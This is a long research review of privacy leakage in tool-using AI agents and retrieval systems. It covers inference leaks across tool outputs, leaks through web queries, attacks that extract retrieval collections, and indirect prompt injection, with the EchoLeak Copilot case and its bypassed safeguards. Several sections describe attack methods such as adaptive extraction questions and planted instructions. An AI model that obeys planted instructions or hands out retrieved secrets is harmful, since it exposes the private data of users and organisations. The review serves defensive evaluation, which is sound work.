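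*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that strict permissions for each tool don't prevent this either, because the agent may have good reason to use every tool. The same paper explains that database remedies don't transfer directly, because checking past queries and adding noise suit statistical questions about a fixed dataset, whereas an agent combines many kinds of text by reasoning in ordinary language. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that the system may not know in advance which sources an agent will read, and calls the problem unsolved in the general case.

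Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control as the most useful single safeguard. Each value carries a label that limits where it may go, and anything the agent derives from the value inherits the label. In the expense example, the bank, calendar, contact and search records could carry labels that exclude the manager, so software could stop the report until someone approved it. But inherited labels do not help when the recipient may see each piece separately, as in the pay database. The combined result then inherits no restriction, so someone has to write a rule about the combination itself.

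### TOP-Bench

TOP-Bench, which Qiao and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, measures how often agents reveal such conclusions. In each of its 1,000 synthetic cases, two or more tool outputs together support a sensitive conclusion that no single output supports.

To build each case, the researchers started with a conclusion that privacy laws or policies would protect, such as a health condition or a legal problem, and split it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a separate tool output with information the task required, so an agent could not do the task properly without also reading the fragments. They added unrelated tools to bring the total to six, then wrote a harmless request that needed all the relevant outputs but did not ask for the conclusion. Language models checked that no single output revealed the conclusion and that the relevant outputs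 together did.

In the test, a model read the request and the descriptions of the six tools and chose which to use. It then received stored outputs from those tools and wrote its answer. A judging model counted a leak if the answer stated or clearly implied the secret conclusion.

| Model, with extended reasoning off | Tasks completed | Secret disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.2% | 88.7% |
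| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 98.8% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 86.4% |

Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret had two fragments to 93.4% when it had five. This may be because an answer that draws on five outputs repeats more of the clues. The unrelated tools did not cause the leaks, since removing them barely changed the rate for the two models the researchers checked.

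One published case shows how a secret can survive redaction. An agent had to check whether two records belonged to the same support workflow. One tool output, with the raw values redacted, showed that a coded marker was present. Another, with the person's identity redacted, explained what the code meant. Qwen3-32B included the meaning in its note, while GPT-5.4 received the same outputs and confirmed the match without mentioning the meaning.

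The same case also raises doubts about how serious the leaks are. The supposed secret is that someone's record contains packet-addressing signals from a network trace, which few people would consider very private. The output that explains the code already contains nearly the same phrase, so a model can leak the secret by copying it, with little inference. But copying is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the leakage rate was still 82.3% in the third of cases whose outputs shared the least wording with the secret.

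Another limitation is that the judging model received only the secret and the answer, so its scores do not reflect who would read the answer. Telling an employee something about himself therefore counts the same as telling his manager. The average rate of 88.6% measures how often models include a conclusion that the task does not need, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they disclose it to someone with no right to know.

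### Attempts to reduce the leakage

Extended reasoning slightly reduced average leakage in the answers of four models, from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the visible reasoning contained the secret in 82.4% of runs, and in 11.0% of runs the secret appeared only in the reasoning. An organisation that logs the reasoning would need to protect those logs too.

Qiao and colleagues also tried three privacy instructions, including one that told the model to report only what the task needs. Without extended reasoning, the best instruction reduced leakage from 89.4% to 86.7%. With extended reasoning, the best reduced it from 81.4% to 69.8%, but task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

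Training worked better than instructions. The team trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 examples of safe, complete answers, then on 1,800 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. On 500 new cases, the trained model still leaked 64.8% of the secrets, compared with 78.4% before training and 74.0% with the best instruction. Completion fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The new cases were built the same way as the training data, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

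### Fragments held by different agents

Secrets can also be split between agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests 119 synthetic scenarios in which each of several agents holds a table that is harmless alone. For example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and a third contains insurance claims. Together, the tables show that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

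An attacking model questioned the agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan, so the results approximate an upper limit on leakage. They also tested whether a questioner could reach harmless conclusions that required the same kind of combination. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of secrets the attacker failed to work out, and the second is the share of harmless conclusions the questioner reached.

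| Model behind the defending agents | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Each agent considers what the questioner may want | Agents share their histories and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, the two figures add up to exactly 100% for both Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means the attacker failed to get a secret as often as the questioner failed to get a harmless conclusion, so these agents apparently could not distinguish sensitive conclusions from harmless ones. Much of the 31% or 34% may therefore be ordinary failure rather than protection.

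Voting gave the two weaker models the best balance between protecting secrets and allowing harmless conclusions. Any agent could block an answer, and each could see what the others had already revealed. The agents also had a list of sensitive combinations, which a real organisation would have to write in advance. With that list and a history of past questions, but no voting, GPT-5 protected 92.1% of secrets and still allowed 64.0% of harmless conclusions. The same information did not help Qwen3-32B, which protected 29.8% of secrets.

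A filter that examines each result separately has no such history. Patil and colleagues point out that this kind of leak can happen even when each agent's own output is sanitised. Consistent pseudonyms could make it easier, because if every connector replaces the customer's number with the same pseudonym, anyone who obtains the three tables can still join them. Using a different pseudonym for each data source would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from matching a customer's payment to her complaint.

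### Private facts in web searches

An agent can also leak private information through the queries it sends. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search both company documents and the web. It assumed an observer, such as a search service operator, who sees all the agent's web queries in order but not the documents, the reasoning or the final answer.

In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a fictional company, Lee's Market, and finds the answer, 15%, in the company's own documents. The agent's next question depends on that answer, so its third web query includes 15%. No single query gives the company's growth, but an observer who reads all three can work it out.

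The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions like these, in which each answer leads to the next question. The researchers tested six openly available models on 344 chains about a company held out of their training experiments. Another language model played the observer. In the main measure, a chain leaks if the observer recovers at least part of a private fact, either unaided or when given a question about it.

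The share of chains with leaks ranged from 9.7% for Gemma4-31B to 42.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma also solved the most chains, 63.6%, so better research does not require more leakage. An instruction to avoid leaks reduced Gemma's rate to 1.9% but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash, which leaked in about 40% of chains with or without it.

Training a model only to do the task better increased leakage. After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 59.3% of chains, up from 48.7%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It also sent about twice as many web queries. When Gurung and colleagues added a training penalty for queries that revealed private information, the model solved 58.1% of chains and leaked in only 6.5%. It named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% before training.

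### Why redacting the retrieved text may not help

Redacting company documents at the connector prevents this kind of leak only if the remaining text does not shape the agent's queries. A filter for personal data would leave the 15% in place, since a growth figure is not on any standard list of sensitive types, and the agent could then copy it into a web query. Removing the figure would stop the observer from learning it from later queries, but it would also stop the agent from answering the next question. The company's name often appears in the user's question, which never passes through the connector, so the agent can use the name in a search even if every retrieved document is redacted.

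The outgoing query is therefore a better place for this filter. Gurung and colleagues tested two filters on web queries, but did not test redaction of retrieved text. The first filter stores the company's name and the named entities in the company text the agent has seen, then removes any matches from later queries. The second removes every named entity it detects, whatever its source.

| Filter on web queries | Untrained Qwen3-4B: chains solved / leaking | Qwen3-4B trained to avoid leaks: chains solved / leaking |
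|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% / 34.0% | 58.1% / 6.5% |
| Removes entities already seen in company text | 48.8% / 11.6% | 57.5% / 2.0% |
| Removes all named entities | 42.5% / 3.8% | 52.6% / 1.1% |

The filter with a memory is the better choice for most uses. It removed about two thirds of the leakage with almost no effect on task performance, while the agent solved noticeably fewer chains with the stricter filter. Both filters work by removing the names and figures that let an observer connect one query with another, so neither has to recognise a sensitive combination.

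These rates come from a deliberately difficult test. The researchers discarded candidate questions if a model's trial searches did not contain the fact linking one document to the next. They describe the setting as close to an upper bound, because a real observer may see only some of the queries, or see them mixed with other users' queries. Some of the private facts also seem minor, such as the number of compliance checkpoints a company had defined.

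However, a better observer would increase leakage. On 100 of the test chains, replacing the observer and judge with Claude Opus 4.7 raised measured leakage from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained model and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the model trained to avoid leaks. Some of the increase may come from more generous judging.

### A search that found no reconstruction

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that someone could piece together from an agent system's traffic. They chose one protected value in each AgentLeak task and excluded the places where it appeared openly. They then used a language model to try to recover the value from the rest.

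| Where the model looked | Cases tested | Apparent recoveries | Confirmed after manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, using clues in the context | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| What two agents had seen | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

The manual review rejected all 550 apparent recoveries. Of the 503 that involved two agents, 443 contained no evidence of the true value. In the other 60, one agent already had the value word for word, so the agents didn't need to combine anything. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that leakage in these tasks was mainly direct, with one agent stating a value and others passing it on. They add that their result does not rule out reconstruction in other material.

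Task design largely explains why this result differs so much from TOP-Bench's. Qiao and colleagues planted clues in TOP-Bench that would reveal each secret, while the AgentLeak tasks were written to study direct disclosure. Many of the protected values in AgentLeak are also impossible to deduce from other facts, as when an agent has details of a customer's complaint but not her account number.

The experiment also used two versions of each task that differed only in the protected value. For example, one version might give a salary of $63,000 and the other $75,000. The surrounding facts are identical, so they cannot reveal the right salary in both versions. Reconstruction could therefore succeed consistently only if the agents left clues after reading the value.

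Ogundoyin and Ikram also combined no more than two channels or two agents at a time. Three quarters of the TOP-Bench cases need at least three tool outputs, so a search of pairs could miss secrets spread across three or more outputs, unless one channel or agent had already gathered several of the pieces.

The large number of pairs makes the result look more precise than it is. The pairs come from at most 485 tasks, each run in several arrangements, and many share the same secret. Even if all 485 tasks were independent and none contained a recoverable secret, the true share of similar tasks that do contain one could be as high as about 0.6%.

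### How common the problem may be

None of these experiments sampled real agent traffic, and Qiao and colleagues state that theirs does not estimate how often such leaks occur in deployed systems. Their 88.6% is surely far too high for ordinary office work, because few requests require an agent to read several pieces of the same secret. Zero is probably too low for secrets that depend on context. Unlike a randomly assigned account number, an illness in a real mailbox is connected to appointments, absences and messages to colleagues.

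The risk should be greatest when an agent searches many sources about one person or project and then writes for someone not involved with that person or project. An organisation could estimate its exposure by showing an employee who has not seen the source documents a sample of the agent's answers and outgoing queries, and asking what confidential facts they can infer.

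## Extracting a document collection by asking questions

Authorized users of a RAG system can sometimes make it repeat the private passages it retrieves, and with enough questions they can copy most of a small collection. In a direct test, redacting the passages before the answering model received them worked far better than telling the model to keep secrets. But even the best version broke about a fifth of its privacy rules under attack, and hiding names and numbers leaves most of a business document readable.

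### Who the attacker is

Suppose the software company in the invented example gives its customers a help assistant that searches old support tickets. A customer asks about double charges, and the system retrieves the five most similar tickets, including Ruth Pellow's, and gives them to the model with the question. The customer should see only an answer based on these tickets. But the model has their full text and also reads what the customer writes, so the customer can try to word the question to make the model copy out the tickets. The customer can then ask about other subjects to retrieve other tickets.

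*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the system and their knowledge of its data. The weakest attacker can only send questions and read answers, and knows nothing about the documents. Most of the experiments below use roughly this attacker, sometimes with an idea of the documents' general subject. The classification also covers attackers who only want to know whether a document is in the collection. For example, a hospital's assistant could reveal that a named patient has a record there without quoting it.

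Two 2024 studies, one by Shenglai Zeng and colleagues and the other by Zhenting Qi and colleagues, showed that RAG systems would repeat retrieved text. Their attacks used fixed sets of questions, which often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. Later that year, other teams built attacks that chose each question based on the earlier answers. The attack in *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, November 2026) recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries. It also recovered 50.7% to 96.3% from four of five systems that screened both questions and answers.

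### What an extraction rate measures

The simplest measure is the share of the collection that an attacker recovers within a fixed number of queries. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, use a different one. If each query retrieves k passages, N queries can reveal at most k × N different passages, so they calculate

leakage = different passages leaked ÷ (k × N).

The tests used 200 queries that each retrieved five passages, so they could extract at most 1,000. The highest leakage was 88.3% of that maximum, from a collection of 577,401 Enron emails. That is about 880 emails, or 0.15% of the collection. At five emails per query, copying the whole collection would take at least 115,481 queries.

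Limiting the number of questions per user is therefore a good defence against someone who wants to copy a large mailbox, but it protects a small collection much less. In a longer run, apparently on 3,633 medical documents, one attack covered 30.4% of the collection after 500 queries and 83.7% after 6,000. A limit also does little against someone who wants one particular record.

### Why some systems leak more than others

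LeakDojo tested six attacks on four collections, using six main language models and eight additional ones. Leakage depended on how many different passages the questions retrieved and how often the model repeated them. Multiplying these two rates gave roughly the measured leakage. On the Enron emails, for example, one attack retrieved 88.4% of the possible maximum with Gemini 3 Flash, and the model leaked text on every query. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack retrieved 75.4%, but the model leaked text on only 12.0% of queries, so overall leakage was 6.8%.

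That doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 safe, because a different attack reached 64.4% with the same model and emails. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (r = 0.578). This correlation is moderate and based on only about a dozen models, but it is plausible because the attacks work by giving the model instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how adding common components to a RAG system affects leakage. A reranker reorders the search results by relevance. A rewriter turns the user's question into several search queries, and a summariser keeps only the parts of each passage that are relevant to the question. The table shows their results averaged over six models and three collections. Faithfulness is a score out of 100 for how well the retrieved text supports the system's answers to ordinary questions.

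| System | Different passages retrieved, share of maximum | Passages leaked, share of maximum | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 73.8% | 14.0% | 75.8 |
| With a reranker | 72.8% | 12.3% | 71.1 |
| With a reranker and a rewriter | 79.3% | 11.8% | 64.0 |
| With all three | 79.2% | 5.0% | 49.4 |

The reranker made little difference to leakage. The rewriter brought up more passages on average but did not increase leakage, although Zhang and colleagues warn that a rewriter makes extraction easier because even poorly chosen questions bring up many passages. The summariser cut leakage by more than half but greatly reduced faithfulness. On the medical collection, however, leakage rose slightly with two of the six models when the summariser was used.

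### Four defences in the February 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks against four defences, mainly on collections of medical consultations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. It scored retrieval separately from generation because an attack can retrieve many passages without getting the model to repeat them.

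One defence discards passages that match the question only weakly. It lowered the retrieval score of the strongest attack from 60.9% to 24.0%, because that attack's questions were not natural language and matched nothing well. Against an attack that used only ordinary-sounding questions, the score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The score is the number of different passages divided by the total number retrieved, and the defence reduces that total, so the score probably rose without more passages leaking. A stricter cut-off stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped legitimate questions from finding their documents.

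Another defence uses a language model to reject questions that appear to seek a copy of the documents. It blocked most attacks, but not the one that used ordinary-sounding questions. That attack copied much less text word for word, though, because the model answering the questions mostly paraphrased.

The other two defences are instructions to the answering model, one not to reveal private information and one to summarise the documents. In an additional test on Vietnamese medical text, the instruction to summarise reduced one attack's score for copied wording from 100% to 4.2%. On Chinese medical text, the same attack's score fell only from 60.7% to 36.1%. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection.

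### Redacting before the model answers

Telling a model to withhold information leaves the private text in its context, and a user can override that instruction with another. If a filter removes Pellow's card number before the model receives the text, no question can make the model repeat it.

The same reasoning applies to accidental disclosure. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that searches past tickets. After its developers replaced user names, project codes and similar values with placeholders, the model stopped copying earlier applicants' real values into new answers and instead wrote templates with blanks.

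*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) is the most direct test of redaction against extraction. Its design principle is that a model must not receive both unfiltered private data and unfiltered text from an untrusted person who will see its output. A redaction model therefore first receives the retrieved passages and the privacy rules, but never the user's question. The answering model then receives the question and the redacted passages.

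The rules are short statements in ordinary language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. During indexing, the system attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning. When a question retrieves passages, the system ranks their attached rules and applies only the highest-ranked ones, so a relevant rule that ranks too low has no effect. Some of the ranking methods the researchers tried use the question, so its wording can influence which rules apply even though the redaction model never receives the question.

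SD-RAG can redact in two styles. The extractive style replaces sensitive words and phrases with placeholders, and the periphrastic style paraphrases the passage.

Al Masoud and colleagues tested both styles on 20 short synthetic articles, using two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The baseline was a single prompt containing the rules, the original text and the user's question. For the attack, they added one simple hand-written instruction meant to make the model ignore its rules and return everything it had received.

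The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer follows. An answer breaks a rule if it contains one of the words the rule should hide, such as a doctor's name. Completeness measures how closely the answer matches the harmless facts in a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Privacy score, ordinary question | Privacy score, attack | Completeness, ordinary question | Completeness, attack |
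|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, no redaction | 50.2% | 19.9% | 0.689 | 0.583 |
| Periphrastic redaction | 72.9% | 58.5% | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| Extractive redaction | 82.7% | 77.9% | 0.598 | 0.582 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 58% is in percentage points (from 19.9% to 77.9%) and applies only under attack. For ordinary questions, the gain was 32.5 points. The baseline broke half the rules even without an attack, which is a strong reason not to rely on small models to protect secrets while they answer.

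Under attack, the answering model generally repeated its input instead of answering. The 77.9% therefore mainly measures how well the redaction model worked, and the attack exposed much of what that model had missed. The score may be somewhat too high, because an answer that conveys a secret in other words does not count as a violation.

### Limits of the SD-RAG result

The test was small and relatively easy. In the main experiment, each article had its own index with an average of six rules, whereas a company might have hundreds of rules for one large collection. Al Masoud and colleagues used a single attack template and did not study attackers who ask a series of questions. They also did not test larger models, which might redact better.

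They also assume that the document store is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a handbook that only staff can edit, but not for a mailbox or ticket system, where outsiders write much of the text. A retrieved document containing planted instructions could disable the redaction.

Another limitation is that when one rule implies another, SD-RAG may apply the first without the second. For example, it might hide a patient's diagnosis but leave in the name of a drug that doctors prescribe only for that disease.

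Al Masoud and colleagues also describe how a correctly redacted answer can still identify someone. Suppose a police database hides the names of people who committed minor offences, and an attacker knows that it contains only one John Doe. The attacker asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system answers that a man did not pay for parking. The attacker can link the offence to John Doe, even though the answer omits his name, because the question named him.

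This happens because the system searches the original text and redacts only the results. A question about Ruth Pellow would still retrieve her ticket, and the questioner would know the redacted answer was about her. Redacting documents before indexing would make it harder to look people up by name, but it would also stop an employee from finding Pellow's ticket when she calls. Access control is a better solution for an internal agent.

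### What an attacker can still extract

Most connector filters remove personal identifiers, which are a small part of a typical document. If a filter masks ten words in a 200-word email about a planned merger, an attacker who extracts the rest still learns about the merger. LeakDojo would count that email as leaked, because an answer only has to reproduce a little more than half of a passage's wording. Masking names would therefore hardly change the leakage rates above. A written policy can also cover merger plans, but Jeon and colleagues found that masking based on such policies misses much of the sensitive information.

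Blocking word-for-word copying isn't enough either. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that blocked matching runs of eight words. It reduced the copying of longer stretches to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each based on the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts because the model had the facts and could paraphrase them. This supports removing sensitive facts before generation, if the filter can recognise them.

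There is little evidence on how much redaction helps. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of RAG protection and found that only 21 (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. Many of the others measured outcomes such as whether an owner could prove that someone had used a document. In one study that did measure disclosure, an anonymisation system left a leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about Enron emails.

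Repeated questions make missed items more dangerous. If a language model redacts Pellow's ticket again for every question, it could miss her card number each time, so the risk grows with each question, as it does with each copy of a name in an email thread. Redacting the ticket once and storing the result would avoid this, but anything the filter missed would stay in the stored copy, and an attacker who works through the whole collection could gather all the missed items.

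### Detecting the attempt

Some defences leave the documents unchanged and try to detect extraction, most obviously by having a language model judge the intent of each question. In LeakDojo, such a filter cut leakage to 2.0% or less for six attacks on a financial collection. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests as harmless tasks, leakage with the same filter was between 11.3% and 59.6%. Adding a check for copied text in the answers lowered it to between 3.2% and 30.0%.

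Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, detect attacks from the search results, so the wording of the question matters less. They reason that an ordinary question matches several related records about equally well, whereas an attempt to extract someone's data matches one record much better than the rest. Their system scores how concentrated the matches are and how far the best match is ahead of the second, and refuses to answer if the combined score is too high.

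Lyu and colleagues measured the share of 100 attack queries that revealed at least one item of personal data, such as a name or phone number. On medical conversations without a defence, the share ranged from 69% to 93% across four attacks. The RAG-CT defence reduced it to zero for the two older attacks and to between 3% and 8% for the two that adapt to earlier answers. Summarising the retrieved text left the share at 40% to 87%. However, the strongest attack still extracted 50 to 67 passages containing private information when RAG-CT was used. Most of that information was presumably medical details, which were not counted as personal data items.

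The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which is a serious omission for a tool meant to block questions. An employee who asks about Pellow's double charge wants exactly one ticket, so a good search would produce the pattern that RAG-CT treats as an attack. The method seems better suited to a public assistant that answers general questions than to an agent that handles individual cases.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, which inserts random strings into the retrieved passages and checks the model's output for them. A normal answer would not include them, so if a string appears, the model is probably copying its input, and CanaryRAG stops the answer. An attacker who knows about the strings might tell the model to leave them out. CanaryRAG therefore runs a parallel check in which a model receives the user's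 question but is also told to repeat the strings. If it fails to, the question probably contains an instruction to hide them.

Xie and colleagues ran two attacks on three test systems, allowing up to 1,500 attempts, and measured the share of a 500-passage collection that the attacks recovered. The attacker knew the general subject and could continue after CanaryRAG detected an attack. RAGFort, one of the defences they used for comparison, reorganises the search index and restricts how the model generates its answer.

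| Defence | Share of collection recovered (lowest and highest) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% to 97.4% |
| Reranker | 48.0% to 95.0% |
| Summariser | 10.4% to 76.0% |
| RAGFort | 37.0% to 53.8% |
| CanaryRAG | 0.2% to 8.8% |

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on at most 0.15% of harmless questions. When attackers tried to evade detection, it caught at least 94.1% of attempts, compared with 23.4% to 51.8% without the parallel check. These are the best results for any defence discussed here, and a company could improve on them by blocking users after several alarms. The false-alarm rate might be higher for an agent that must quote contracts or error messages exactly, since the harmless questions came from ordinary question-answering datasets.

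The two detectors' scores aren't comparable, because RAG-CT counts attack queries that reveal personal data, while CanaryRAG counts passages that an attacker can reconstruct closely. Xie and colleagues say they aim to prevent large-scale copying and do not guarantee the privacy of any individual fact. Someone who asks a normal question about Pellow's job and gets a normal answer would not trigger the alarm. Redaction can remove such a fact if the filter recognises it, so the two methods complement each other. For the most confidential material, such as trade-secret algorithms, Xie and colleagues advise against using a RAG system at all.

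## Hidden instructions in retrieved content

An attacker who cannot question an agent may still be able to plant instructions in an email, support ticket or web page that the agent reads. Redaction reduces the data an attacker can steal this way, but it doesn't remove the instructions or stop the agent from sending data out. In one study, a filter for planted instructions blocked every attack in a standard test but let through 30% in a harder one. Checks on where an agent may send data have worked better so far, though the strictest ones also prevent much ordinary work.

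### Three conditions for theft

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the system will later retrieve, rather than typing questions into it as in the extraction attacks on RAG systems. Microsoft (2025) describes the risk as a model misinterpreting specially crafted data as instructions. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one input, with no reliable boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read.

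Anyone can open a support ticket at the invented software company, so a stranger could submit one containing instructions for the support agent. If an employee then asks the agent to work through the day's tickets and it follows the stranger's instructions, it does so with the employee's permissions. The stranger needs no account and no direct contact with the agent.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) names three conditions that together make data theft possible. The agent reads content from outsiders, it has confidential data in its context, and it can act on the outside world through tools. The support agent meets all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, opens customer records and sends email.

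Redaction at the connector weakens the second condition but not the other two. Planted instructions can also increase the amount of data at risk. If the filters remove 90% of the sensitive items that the agent retrieves, a refund that requires 10 items leaves one exposed, but an instruction that leads the agent to read 1,000 items leaves about 100. A cap on how many records the agent can open per task would therefore be a useful addition to redaction.

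Some attacks don't involve private data, so redaction doesn't prevent them. For example, a hijacked agent might pay the wrong account or delete files.

Redaction removes sensitive values, such as Ruth Pellow's card number, but does not change a planted instruction unless it contains such a value. An injection filter sits in the same place and removes text meant to direct the agent, but not the card number. People call both "sanitising" tool outputs, so a buyer needs to ask which one a product does.

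### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the case. Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could open, so all of that material was at risk. The employee only had to use Copilot for ordinary work after the email arrived, without clicking on anything.

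The researchers got past all three of Copilot's relevant safeguards: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a restriction on which sites its interface could load content from.

They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE lists the product as an exclusively hosted service, and customers had nothing to install. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, so EchoLeak is good evidence that such theft was possible in a widely used product, but not a case of actual theft.

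Redaction at Copilot's mail and file connectors would have limited the damage, because Copilot could not have sent out card numbers or passwords that the filter had already removed. But much of the confidential prose, such as plans and negotiations, would probably have remained, as it did in Jeon and colleagues' tests of masking. The attacker's email would also have passed through the filter, since it did not need to contain personal data, and data could still have left the organisation by the same route.

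Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside senders strictly separate from internal documents. They mention reports that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Blocking external messages would remove the first condition for theft, but it wouldn't work for a support agent, whose job is to read them.

Similar flaws have appeared since. In June 2025, researchers reported one called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against real users before the fix in August. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, with a severity of 7.1, that could disclose information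 if the user took some action. Microsoft has fixed it. Microsoft now advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen and to design systems that contain it.

### Filters for planted instructions

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested two simple filters that they call firewalls. Each is a language model with a short set of instructions. The input filter reads each tool call before it goes out and removes data that the tool does not need. The output filter reads what the tool returns and removes any instruction unrelated to the user's task.

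Their main test was AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent works in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages. The security test pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, giving 949 combinations, and plants instructions in the text that the tools return. AgentDojo records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

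| Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Input filter | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Output filter | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The output filter did best, and adding the input filter reduced the number of completed tasks with no benefit. A more conventional detector, which classifies text as an attack or not, let 8.0% of attacks succeed and reduced task completion to 41.5% when there was no attack. Removing only the suspicious passage seems much less disruptive.

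None of this is redaction. The output filter is explicitly instructed to leave personal and sensitive information in place. An organisation that installed it would have strong protection against the benchmark's attacks, but the model provider would still receive every card number. The input filter is closer to redaction, although it acts on data leaving the agent. It was most effective against attempts to steal personal data, and it had nothing to remove when an attack needed no extra data.

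It is somewhat unclear how much the output filter reduces task completion when there is no attack. The paper gives a completion rate of 74.1% with the filter, but a more detailed table gives 67.7%, so the drop was either 9 or 15 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which performance had dropped and attributed two of the drops to the filter and the rest to the agent's mistakes. They also report that the filter raised no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with those two tasks.

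The output filter also reduced successful attacks on three other benchmarks, from 56.1% to 0% on τ-bench, from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, and from 68.8% to 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. The abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks is therefore too strong. The rate on Agent Security Bench stayed at 16.3% because that benchmark counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

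### Problems with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues are themselves sceptical of these scores. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack fails. Some of AgentDojo's checks are also too strict. In one task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the task is marked as failed if that person also receives any other message. Correcting such errors raised the undefended agent's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

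A more serious problem is that Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent did not choose them. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the share of successful attacks fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from the benchmark's design. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a filter that deleted every tool output would get a perfect score.

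The attacks were also too easy. The researchers built a harder test in AgentDojo's Slack environment. Its attacks used less obvious wording, and if one failed, a language model revised it based on what the filter had blocked. The output filter's failure rate rose from 0% to 30.0%. PromptArmor, a similar defence by another team, failed against 75.5% of the attacks. For an organisation facing a persistent attacker, the 30% is more relevant than the 0%.

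Rahman and Kim reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. In their small synthetic test environment, defences that relied on a text's wording could fail when the wording changed, even with a model that had resisted every plainly worded attack. Two defences that did not depend on wording held up. One limited the agent to a fixed list of destinations, and the other kept the secret away from the part of the system that read outside text.

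The result for the fixed list follows from how the test defined a leak, which was mainly as the secret going to a destination not on the list. Each agent also took only one step, and the secret had no legitimate use in the task. When Rahman and Kim tried the same kind of attack on ChatGPT, all 48 valid attempts failed, and they could not determine why. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed products would leak.

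Like the second defence, redaction can keep secrets from the model that reads outside text. A connector does this by replacing each API key it detects with a placeholder.

### Private data in ordinary tool calls

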